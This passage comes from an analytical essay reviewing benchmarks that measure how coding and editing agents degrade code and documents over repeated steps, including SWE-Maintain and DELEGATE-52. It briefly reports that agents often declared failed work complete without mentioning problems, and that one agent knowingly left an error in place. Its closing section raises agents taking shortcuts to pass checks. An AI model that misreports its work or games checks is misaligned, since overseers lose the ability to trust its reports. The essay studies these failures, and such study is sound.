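| What carries over | Code and conversation | Code and conversation | Code | Code |
| Who wrote the starting code | The project's developers | Nobody in most tasks; earlier developers in migration tasks | The project's developers | Nobody or almost nobody in 34 tasks; developers in 35 |
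| Can the agent see the tests? | Only the project's existing ones | No | Yes, but it can't run them | Sample tests in many steps |
| Length | 9–23 milestones | 5–15 rounds | Up to 20 rounds | 5–15 steps |
| After a failure | The run continues | The run ends | The failure can become a new requirement | The run continues |

### When one early mistake fails every later step

Like SlopCodeBench, most of these benchmarks rerun old tests at each new step. But if a step counts as passed only when every old and new test passes, one unrepaired mistake makes every later step fail.

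Take a run of eight steps with ten new tests each. The agent passes every new test, but at step two it breaks one test from step one and never repairs it. The same run gets very different results under different rules:

| Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All old and new tests must pass | SlopCodeBench's strict rate, SWE-Milestone's resolve rate | 1 of 8 steps passed |
| The same, but the run ends at the first failure | EvoCode-Bench | 1 of 8; steps three to eight never happen |
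| Only the new tests must pass | SlopCodeBench's isolated rate | 8 of 8 |
| Weigh fixed tests against broken ones | SWE-Milestone's score | About 96% |
| Count a break only at the step where it happens | SWE-Chain's regression count | One regression |

The first rule reflects the user's experience, since the program really is broken for seven steps out of eight, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent did step seven. It also helps explain why SWE-Milestone's resolve rates are so low and why the resolved milestones come mostly from early in the sequence. With more than 6,000 old tests per milestone, one lasting break is enough to stop an agent from resolving any more milestones.

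*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 320 requests across 32 web applications. It combines results over a range of thresholds for how much failure a user would tolerate, instead of choosing a single cutoff.

Shen and colleagues argue for stopping a run at the first failure because later results would otherwise mix the agent's ability to carry out new instructions with its ability to repair a broken program. But this rule makes inheritance hard to measure. Their main score counts a round if any of four attempts passes all tests through that round. They compare it with a clean-start score, where the agent attempts each round once, starting from a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 got 54.0 on the main score and 76.7 from a clean start. Opus 4.6 had the best clean-start score, 78.9, but got only 44.0 on the main score.

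It is tempting to read such gaps as the damage done by an agent's own code. But suppose an agent passes every round with probability 0.767, whatever state the code is in. A task has about nine rounds, and a single attempt that ends at the first failure would earn on average

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} 0.767^i \approx 0.33$$

Taking the best of four attempts raises the figure to about 69% if the attempts fail independently. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same places, so we would expect a result between 33% and 69% even with no inherited damage. Opus 4.7's score of 54.0% falls in that range.

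Inherited damage may well be part of the gap, but two other findings can't show how large a part. First, clean-start pass rates stayed between 52% and 57% from round three to round eight while the main score kept falling. This makes harder instructions an unlikely cause, but the stop rule would produce the same pattern. Second, Shen and colleagues report that agents could solve 57% of their failed rounds from a clean start. Those failed rounds seem to include ones the agents never reached, because the count includes 2,931 failures at round seven, whereas another of the paper's analyses has only 54 failed attempts at round six.

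### How do the newest models do?

SWE-Milestone's published results stop at models from early 2026. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine later models in November on 69 tasks with 574 steps. Each step is a substantial job with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Most steps also retest earlier behaviour, and a run counts as solved only if every step passes.

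| Model | Runs solved | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any of the nine models. Successive upgrades of a language or standard were the hardest. Across all models, 2.9% of runs on these tasks succeeded, compared with 15.0% on tasks that only make existing code faster. Unlike the speed tasks, upgrades sometimes reverse earlier behaviour, much like the contradictions in EvoCode-Bench.

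Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of this gap is probably damage inherited from earlier steps, but a similar gap could arise without any, because some runs pair a weak model with a hard task throughout. Suppose 40% of runs pass each step with probability 0.75, the other 60% pass each with probability 0.05, and earlier steps have no effect on later ones. The pass rate would then be 69% after a success and 15% after a failure, close to what Zeng and colleagues observed. They plan to add runs that start each step from a reference solution, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

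Their case studies do show agents accepting faults in inherited code. In a task on software for three-dimensional scans, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It left the error in place because the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Agents often failed to detect or report problems. In 52% of failed steps, the agent declared the work complete and mentioned no problem.

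Agents often fail to fix their code even after being told which stated requirements it doesn't meet. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models this feedback along with new and clarified requirements. The best model eventually completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, but across all models, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two rounds of correction.

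## Is agent-written code harder to maintain?

An agent that fails late in a sequence may have met a harder task, or it may have inherited worse code. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to separate these explanations. Their tests included the python_unidiff tasks. Agents did worse on their own code than on the developers' code mainly when their own code was already broken. When it worked, they did about as well on both.

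### One task, two histories

SWE-Maintain contains 100 three-step sequences taken from the edit histories of 50 Python projects. Each step is a change the project's developers made, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and comes with a short instruction and hidden tests.

As in the python_unidiff example, the agent attempts each later step twice, once starting from code with the developers' changes for the earlier steps (the developers' history) and once from code with its own changes (its own history). Both attempts use the same instruction, model, harness, limits and hidden tests, and every attempt begins in a fresh session.

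For each later step, let $Y^D$ be 1 if the agent succeeds from the developers' history and 0 if it fails, and let $Y^A$ be the same for its own history. The estimand, the quantity that the benchmark is meant to estimate, is the average difference between them:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y^A - Y^D]$$

A negative value means the agent does worse when it builds on its own work. A task that the agent solves from both histories, or from neither, adds zero. Both attempts are at the same task, so its difficulty alone can't create a gap.

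The comparison also needs a developers' history that is itself sound. Suppose the developers deliberately changed a feature at step three, so that a test from step one no longer applied. Any agent that followed the instructions would fail the old test, and the benchmark would record damage that nobody had done. Pan and colleagues therefore replayed the developers' changes in order and kept a sequence only if

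$$S_i \models T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $S_i$ is the code after the developers' change for step $i$, $T_i$ is the set of tests for that step, and $\models$ means that the code passes the tests. At six of the third steps, the developers intentionally changed something that an earlier test checked, so the researchers retired the outdated tests. With those tests removed, any earlier test that fails in an agent's history must fail because of something the agent did or failed to do.

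Each attempt runs only once, so some pairs will disagree by chance. Step one gives a rough estimate of this effect, because both histories start there from identical code and the true difference is zero. The measured difference was 1.8 percentage points in favour of the agent's history (95% interval 0.0 to +3.7), in the opposite direction from the losses that followed.

### Where the loss comes from

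Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with the models GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They compared 1,996 pairs of attempts at later steps, with one attempt in each pair building on the agent's own earlier changes and the other on the developers'. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when building on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss grew from 4.0 points at step two, where the agent inherits one of its own changes, to 7.2 at step three, where it inherits two.

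Under a stricter standard, which also requires all earlier tests to pass, success fell from 33.6% when agents started from the developers' code to 19.6% when they started from their own. In 346 of the 1,996 pairs, agents met this standard only when starting from the developers' code, and in 66 only when starting from their own, a net loss of 14.0 points ($(346 - 66)/1996$). Both losses appeared in all ten combinations of system and model.

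The researchers then split the pairs according to whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests before the new task began.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Strict success from developers' code | Strict success from own code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
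| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All earlier tests pass and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

In 68% of pairs, the agent's code already failed at least one earlier test. Only 1.9% of the attempts that started from such code ended with every test passing. But this standard is strict, because the agent had to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned, without seeing the test that exposed it.

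In 28% of these cases, the agent had made no valid change at the previous step, so the earlier feature was missing. In another 26%, the errors involved names that were missing or functions that took the wrong arguments. Some of these errors may have occurred only because the agent chose a different name from the one the developers' tests expected.

Still, agents solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from their own broken code. The gap was 4.4 points (−7.7 to −1.0) when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, so mismatched names can't be the whole explanation.

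The disadvantage disappeared where all earlier tests passed. An agent's earlier change sometimes happens to solve a later task too, which would make its own history look better, so Pan and colleagues removed 10 pairs where this had happened and 18 that they couldn't check. Across the remaining pairs, the difference was +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that agents' technical debt lies mainly in inherited test failures, with no measurable code debt. Consistent with this, in the 325 pairs where an agent met the strict standard from both histories, it typically used only about 3% more tokens on its own code.

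### A repeated mistake and a narrow fix

In python_unidiff, the agent repeated its line-splitting mistake in the constructor and left the faulty function from the first step unchanged. Wrapping the string properly in the constructor, as it did when it worked from the developers' code, would have solved the new task. The agent would still have missed the strict standard, because the older function would have stayed broken.

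A second case comes from parse_crontab, a library that reads timetables in the format of cron, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. At step one, the agent had to make the library run under Python 3, which had dropped `xrange`, a function that older programs used for loops. The developers added a few lines at the top of the file that redefined `xrange` for the rest of the file and defined `_number_types`, a list of the kinds of number the code accepts. The agent changed only lines inside the one function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests at steps one and two.

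By step three, later commits from the project had added a function that used `xrange` and `_number_types`, which only the developers' fix had defined. The agent was then asked to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from code containing its own earlier changes, 8 of the 10 tests failed with an undefined-name error in code unrelated to weekdays.

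This is what Pan and colleagues call code debt. The agent's fix worked and passed every test for two steps, but it left the code harder to build on than the developers' version. A benchmark that stopped after two steps would have missed this debt.

The example is weaker evidence because the code that broke came from the developers, who wrote it with their own fix in place. A programmer adding the same function to the agent's version would probably have noticed that `xrange` was missing, so some of the failure comes from combining the developers' history with the agent's. Pan and colleagues don't explain how the project's later commits got into the agent's version, even though their protocol otherwise carries forward only the agent's own changes.

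### Is code debt really negligible?

The evidence that inherited test failures do harm is strong. The claim that working agent code carries no penalty rests on a narrower base.

The result depends on the definition of success. On the strict standard, which also requires earlier tests to keep passing, the difference was +2.7 points, and its interval rules out a loss of more than half a point. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of three points remains possible. The strict result is better because agents working on their own code less often broke an earlier test while solving the new task.

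The subgroup also contains only cases where the agents' earlier work succeeded, and its tasks were easier. With the developers' histories, agents met the strict standard on 54.3% of the subgroup's tasks, compared with 23.7% of the rest. Pairing keeps the comparison fair within the subgroup, but it doesn't measure code debt in the other two-thirds of cases, where an agent's code may have been both broken and awkward.

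Selection causes a further problem at step three. The subgroup there includes only code that passed the tests for steps one and two, so the agent must already have built on its own first change successfully. If the first change was so awkward that it caused the agent to fail step two, the sequence would count as an inherited test failure at step three, so the split can mislabel code debt as test failure.

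The changes and projects in SWE-Maintain were also small. The typical developer change altered 17 lines in one file, and the typical project had about 1,700 lines of Python. An agent at step three therefore inherits only two small edits of its own, and 55 of the 200 later steps have no functional connection with the earlier ones, so debt that builds up over dozens of changes would hardly show. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. A stronger model would presumably leave fewer failing tests, and code debt could then make up a larger share of whatever harm remained.

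Pan and colleagues found no structural property that predicted harm, but this is also weak evidence because they had only 36 cases in which working agent code seemed to have hurt the next task. Their results are consistent with each standard deviation of excess lines in the agent's earlier change doing anything from halving the odds of harm to raising them about 2.7 times. A clearer pattern was that the agent was more likely to succeed when building on its own code but fail when building on the developers' if its earlier change had touched functions that the next task also needed to change.

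The most direct challenge comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their test, CodeThread, uses 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of the SWE-bench kind and works as follows:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that a task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent writes the missing code. Its version must pass all the tests that the human version passed, and must not already solve the benchmark's task.
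3. The same agent attempts that task on its own version and on the human one.

The agent therefore never starts from failing tests, by design. If inherited test failures were the whole problem, agents should do equally well on both versions. Patel and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the four benchmarks. Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest loss was 13.1 points, and the average was about 5.5 points across the four models on the 406 tasks where all of them can be compared. That average is almost the same as the overall loss in SWE-Maintain.

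Ordinary measures of complexity and length in the agent's first version did not explain the gap. Differences in how the two versions checked input or handled errors explained it better. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human version raised an error. Among tasks that an agent solved on only one of the two versions, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the versions differed in this way (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). An AI judge traced the failing test to such a difference in only 20.6% of the cases it examined, so most of the gap is still unexplained.

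It isn't obvious whether this counts as code debt. Pan and colleagues' method would classify it that way because all the earlier tests pass. But the code's behavior has changed slightly, and the change would have failed a more thorough set of tests. The border between the two kinds of debt therefore depends partly on how much the tests cover.

Other differences between the two benchmarks may explain their conflicting results. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites whole functions that the next task has to change, whereas many later steps in SWE-Maintain barely touch the agent's earlier work. CodeThread also tested older models. Models may have seen the developers' code and the eventual fix during training, which would make the human version easier to work with. Pan and colleagues raise this possibility for their own benchmark, but it applies at least as much to CodeThread, whose tasks come from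 well-known public benchmarks. Both benchmarks ran each attempt once.

### What would reconcile this with rising erosion?

Agents' programs in SlopCodeBench grew steadily more eroded and verbose, yet SWE-Maintain found no penalty. Both results can be true because code can get untidier over two or three small steps without making an agent fail. Today's agents may also cope well with untidy code, which would fit the finding that removing erosion hardly changed pass rates.

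Longer sequences with paired histories would help, but the selection problem would soon return because hardly any agent's code would still pass every test. To avoid this, researchers could add a third starting point by repairing the agent's code before each later step until it passed all earlier tests, without changing its structure. The gap in results between the repaired code and the developers' code would then measure code debt in every sequence, including those where the agent had failed. If that gap widened over 20 steps as erosion rose, erosion would probably be harmful. If the gap stayed near zero, erosion would matter mostly to people who have to read the code.

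Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent's own technical debt makes its later tasks fail. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan to compare how fast technical debt grows across releases when agents or humans make the changes. But the study will measure debt with code analysers, and its agents will start each fix from the developers' code, so it won't show how an agent's debt affects its later tasks.

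### When people maintain the code

A person may struggle with code that an agent handles easily, or the reverse. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how easily people can build on code written with AI tools. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 76 working versions, 39 written with AI tools and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and added another feature without AI.

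Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. Times varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.56$), and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished code was also about equally good. On CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to understand and change, the averages were 8.49 and 8.44. (The company that makes CodeHealth, CodeScene, employs the lead researcher.)

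The experiment could have missed a real effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the completion times are their own estimates. Developers were randomly assigned a version to maintain, but the use of AI to write those versions was not randomly assigned. Developers who liked AI tools used them, and that group had more Java beginners.

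The code was not really agent-written either. The experiment ran in late 2024, when participants used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT most, and the researchers saw nobody hand the entire task to an autonomous agent. Only versions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the result is most comparable with the SWE-Maintain subgroup where earlier tests passed, which also showed no clear disadvantage.

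A less reassuring picture comes from projects observed over many months. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, identified 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters:

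$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{adopters}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{others}}$$

This removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general slowdown in open-source work. The version He and colleagues used also allows for projects adopting Cursor at different times. The method assumes that the two groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor. Their histories before adoption were consistent with that assumption, though no test can prove it.

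After adoption, warnings from an automatic code analyser rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain in speed was gone after two months.

Much of the added complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of the codebase, complexity was still about 9% higher, but the effect on warnings was no longer significant. So Cursor's users seem to have written a lot more code, and somewhat more complex code for its size. The same analysis linked higher complexity in one month with fewer new lines in the next, as one would expect from technical debt. The researchers doubt that debt alone erased the gain in speed, and suspect that some developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

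These numbers cover whole projects, not just the code that agents wrote. He et al. dated adoption by the appearance of a Cursor configuration file. The file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not which lines it wrote. Comparison projects may have used other AI tools. At least half the projects that adopted Cursor had three or fewer contributors, so the results might differ for larger teams with strict code review. Cursor's agent mode became the default only in February 2025, near the end of the adoption period.

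Two field studies from 2026 follow agents' contributions more directly. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked the lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source projects until someone changed them or 2025 ended. Developers were slower to change agents' code than human code in the same project, which suggests that agents' code isn't disposable. By the end of the year, they had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human ones. At any given time, an unchanged line from an agent was about 17% less likely than an unchanged human line to be changed next (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.93).

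That calculation gives every pull request the same weight. When every line counts equally, a few huge pull requests dominate, and the difference is no longer significant (0.91, 0.69 to 1.20). Bug fixes made up a similar share of later changes to agent-written code (35.6%) and human-written code (32.5%). Most of the agent contributions came from Copilot, Codex and Devin, with only 31 pull requests from Claude Code. Rahman and colleagues could not confirm that the agent had made any substantial change in about one in eight of the contributions they audited. The sample also included only merged code, so it probably left out the agents' worst work.

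*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same 100 projects. Over at least six months, developers changed the agents' files less often, with about half as many commits in the first month. Bug fixes also made up a smaller share of the changes to agents' files (11.7% against 16.8% for humans' files). The two field studies draw on the same public dataset of agents' pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

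Code that is rarely changed isn't necessarily good. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid a file because they find it hard to understand, or nobody may be using it. Both studies counted changes but didn't measure how long each one took, which Borg and colleagues tried to measure. Humans made 83% of the later commits to agents' files, so we can learn little from the field evidence about what happens when an agent maintains its own code for months.

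## What happens to a document that an agent edits again and again?

A codebase usually comes with tests that reveal at least some of the damage an agent does, but most documents have no tests. If an agent changes one amount in an account book while rearranging it, the file still opens and looks normal, and the wrong amount is there when the next edit begins. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark to measure this kind of damage. It has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, such as accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

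Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten possible edits, and "distractor" files on the same topic that none of the edits require. In the main experiment the models had no tools, so they were not strictly agents. They read all the files and wrote out the changed ones in full. A smaller experiment gave tools to four of the models.

### Edits that should cancel out

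Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and experts would need a long time to write such answers for 52 fields. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing every edit with one that reverses it. For example, one of its documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge those files into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the ledger it started from, so the benchmark can score a model by comparing its final ledger with the original.

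In symbols, the model $M$ applies the forward instruction $x^{\rightarrow}$ to the document $s$, then applies the backward instruction $x^{\leftarrow}$ to the result $t$:

$$t = M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\, x^{\leftarrow})$$

The score is the similarity between $s$ and $\hat{s}$, here given out of 100. The next pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from $\hat{s}$, so any entry the model dropped during the split stays missing. A full run has ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, each in a fresh session. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban explained that the models don't know whether an edit is forward or backward.

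Some edits would lose information even if the model did them perfectly. Reordering the sections of a report, for example, leaves no record of the old order in the text. For edits like this, the model is also instructed to save the missing information in a separate file.

A character-by-character comparison would punish harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g. Each domain therefore has its own program that breaks the document into meaningful parts and compares those. For recipes, the score is

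$$\text{sim} = 0.4 \times \text{ingredients} + 0.4 \times \text{steps} + 0.2 \times \text{tips}$$

Shuffling the ingredient list doesn't lower the score, while changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers it a lot. A 25-point loss therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong, although the paper describes it as corrupting 25% of the content.

Laban and colleagues also tried general-purpose measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge. On documents that had kept roughly their original length, the judge's ratings correlated only 0.47 with the domain-specific scores, and it tended to overrate damaged documents that looked intact. This comparison uses the domain-specific scores as the ground truth, so by itself it can't show that they are the better measure. I think the butter example is stronger evidence for them than the correlation is.

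### How much the models lost

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, the average loss was about 50 points across all models and about 25 for the three strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4). Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models were ready (17 of 19).

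The Python result is compatible with the trouble agents had with real codebases because the two kinds of test measure different things. DELEGATE-52 checks whether a short program is still intact after the model rearranges it and puts it back, without requiring the model to add features that must work with thousands of existing ones.

Most of the damage came in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip, and these failures account for more than 80% of the total loss in every model. 45% of GPT 5.4's runs and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had no critical failures in 20 interactions. A few clean edits at the start are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

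The damage from stronger models may also be harder to spot. The researchers separated missing content from wrong content by counting the parts of a document, such as ledger entries, before and after editing. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80 out of 100, they attribute 5 points of the loss to deletion and 15 to corruption. Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count can miss deletions, since a model that drops five entries and invents five others leaves the total unchanged.

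### Why two interactions can't stand in for twenty

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1. After twenty, GPT 5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1.

One could estimate the long score from the short one by assuming that every round trip preserves the same share of what is left. GPT 5 would then end at $0.915^{10}$, or about 41 out of 100. The projections in this table are calculated from that assumption and don't come from the paper.

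| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Projected score after 20 | Measured score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 14 | 35.5 | 85.8% |
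| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 6 | 35.8 | 80.6% |

Every projection is too low, though by very different amounts. The damage slows down, and having less content left to lose can't be the only reason, because the projections already account for that.

Losses slow partly because edits repeat. Most environments have fewer than ten edits, so some are used again before the run ends. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had models repeat a single pair of edits ten times. GPT 5.4's score fell from 94.0 to 87.1, compared with 94.7 to 66.9 in the same environments when the edits varied. But in the main experiment, losses slowed even before any edit repeated. Each environment had at least five edits, so the first five round trips were all different, yet GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of its remaining score in the first and only 3.2% in the fifth.

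Differences between documents could explain much of the rest. Suppose 70% of documents never suffer any damage and the other 30% lose 19% of their remaining score in every round trip. The average is 94.3 after one round trip and about 74 after ten, close to GPT 5.4's scores, even though no document's rate of loss ever changes. The average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents have already lost most of their score. This explanation is also incomplete, because GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7 after 100 interactions in a longer experiment, and the average in the example could never fall below 70. Some of the sturdier documents must eventually get damaged too.

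The same idea helps compare GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5. In the first round trip, Kimi K2.5 had critical failures in 18.5% of its runs and GPT 5 in 14.9%. By the end, GPT 5 had the higher rate, at 71.5% against 61.3%. GPT 5 went on to fail in many environments where it had started well, while Kimi K2.5's failures stayed more concentrated, a difference that a single round trip can't reveal.

Early damage can also affect later edits. An AI judge reviewed steps from the lowest-scoring round trips and found that 8% of the instructions had become impossible to carry out because earlier errors had removed the content they referred to. Still, there is no sign in the averages that damaged documents generally pick up more damage. Documents get worse because new errors add to old ones that nobody repairs. To find out whether the old errors also cause new ones, researchers would need to run the tenth edit on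 both the damaged document and the original, as Pan and colleagues did with code.

Short tests also understate how much distractor files and longer documents lower an agent's score. Removing the distractor files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 after twenty. In a test of document size across five domains, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on 1,000-token documents and 90.1 on 10,000-token documents after two interactions. After twenty, it scored 91.4 and 59.9.

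The gap in scores between smaller and larger documents widens from 7 points to 31 over repeated edits. Laban and colleagues say that the harm from larger documents "snowballs", but a constant rate of loss would have widened the gap even more, to about 41 points. No special interaction between document size and the number of edits is therefore needed to explain the widening.

### Is undoing an edit a fair test?

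A model could get a perfect score on a round-trip test by doing nothing, since the document would be unchanged. To see how often this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 steps. Models attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% of steps they did only part of it, which probably makes the edit easier to reverse and the score slightly too high.

A more basic limitation is that the backward edit can hide a mistake in the forward one. Suppose the model puts a restaurant bill in the travel file when it splits the Hack Club ledger. Merging the files in date order puts the bill back where it was, so the score is perfect. But the treasurer who asked for the split would have received a wrong travel total. The benchmark measures whether content survives, so a high score is only weak evidence that each edit was correct.

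The method can also exaggerate damage, because a model may lose points on an unclear instruction even when it interprets the instruction sensibly. The researchers tried to remove such cases by running every pair of edits five times with each of two models and reviewing the pairs on which both models scored below 80. This check would have missed a pair whose wording consistently lowered scores by ten points.

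The workload is also unusual. The edits are meant to resemble requests from an auditor or a grant writer, but few people have a ledger split up and reassembled ten times in a row without checking it. Much everyday editing is smaller, like correcting a date. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0 on edits that needed one kind of operation and 82.6 on those that needed five, so simpler requests would presumably do less damage. Because every edit must be reversible, the test also excludes common jobs such as shortening a text or improving its style.

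Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure task success or user outcomes. That seems right. The 25-point loss is evidence that unsupervised editing can ruin a document without the user noticing, but it is not an estimate of how much such editing will damage an office worker's files.

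A test with permanent edits could check whether each edit was right, but it would again need correct answers. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which presents a benchmark for editing office files, outlines what a chained version would require: independently prepared target documents, and separate results for edits that start from a reference file and edits that start from the agent's own file. *LEDGER* (2026), a system for editing long documents, comes with 160 test cases that each apply three to five dependent edits in a row. These cases are closer to ordinary revision than DELEGATE-52's runs, but much shorter.

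### Would better tools prevent the damage?

All four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did worse than without them, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 without tools and 68.3 with them. This is surprising, because an agent with tools can change a single line without retyping the rest of the document.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, questioned this result on Hacker News. The harness let agents read a file, write a whole file or run Python code, but had no command for replacing or inserting a piece of text. An agent that reads a file and then writes it all out again is doing much the same as a model without tools.

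The agents could have made small changes by writing Python programs, and GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs for so many kinds of file as they work, and that they rewrite entire files when they get stuck. He recommends tools made for a particular format, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. Microsoft Research cautions that the harness does not represent production systems.

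The experiment shows that basic tools don't solve the problem, but it doesn't show how much help better tools would be. A replace command should protect the rest of a document when an agent corrects one date. It would help less when an agent splits a ledger, because every entry has to move.

*PatchWrite* (2026) tests the more cautious approach on scientific manuscripts drafted by AI. The agent may change only a limited range of lines, and the system keeps the change only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. Readers compared 16 pairs of drafts and, when the facts had to stay the same, preferred the one with the limited edit every time. But passing the checks did not guarantee that an edit fixed the fault. After a change to the prompt, the system no longer rejected any edits, but the share of accepted edits that met a strict test of whether they had fixed the fault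 fell from 93.75% to 84.9%.

Rewriting whole files carries another risk when several people share a document. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change a paper's title. While it works, a co-author revises a section. The agent then saves the full text it read earlier with the new title, which erases the co-author's revision. The paper compiles and the title is correct, so nothing looks wrong. RevGuard applies fixed checks before it accepts an agent's edit. DELEGATE-52 would not detect this problem because only one model at a time works on its documents.

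### Newer models

The newest model in DELEGATE-52's published scores is GPT 5.4, from March 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current models. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o ended at 14.7, and GPT 5.4 reached 71.5 only 16 months later. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the scale if progress continued at this rate, though he expects the larger and more unusual files of real companies to remain difficult.

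*AVCodeEdit* (2026), a different test in which agents edit audio and video through code, provides some evidence that newer models still damage what they were supposed to leave alone. In one experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models made three edits in a row to each of 50 projects. Among the checks on preserved source material that passed at first, 88% to 92% still passed by the third round, depending on the model. The agents' own earlier edits held up slightly better, with more than 92% of those checks still passing. All three edits happened in one continuous session, so the growing transcript may have contributed to the losses.

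## Do longer tests expose shortcuts taken to pass a check?

An agent may enter a wrong amount in a ledger by accident or to make the totals match. The ledger looks much the same either way, so evaluators need a way to tell shortcuts from other causes of later failures.

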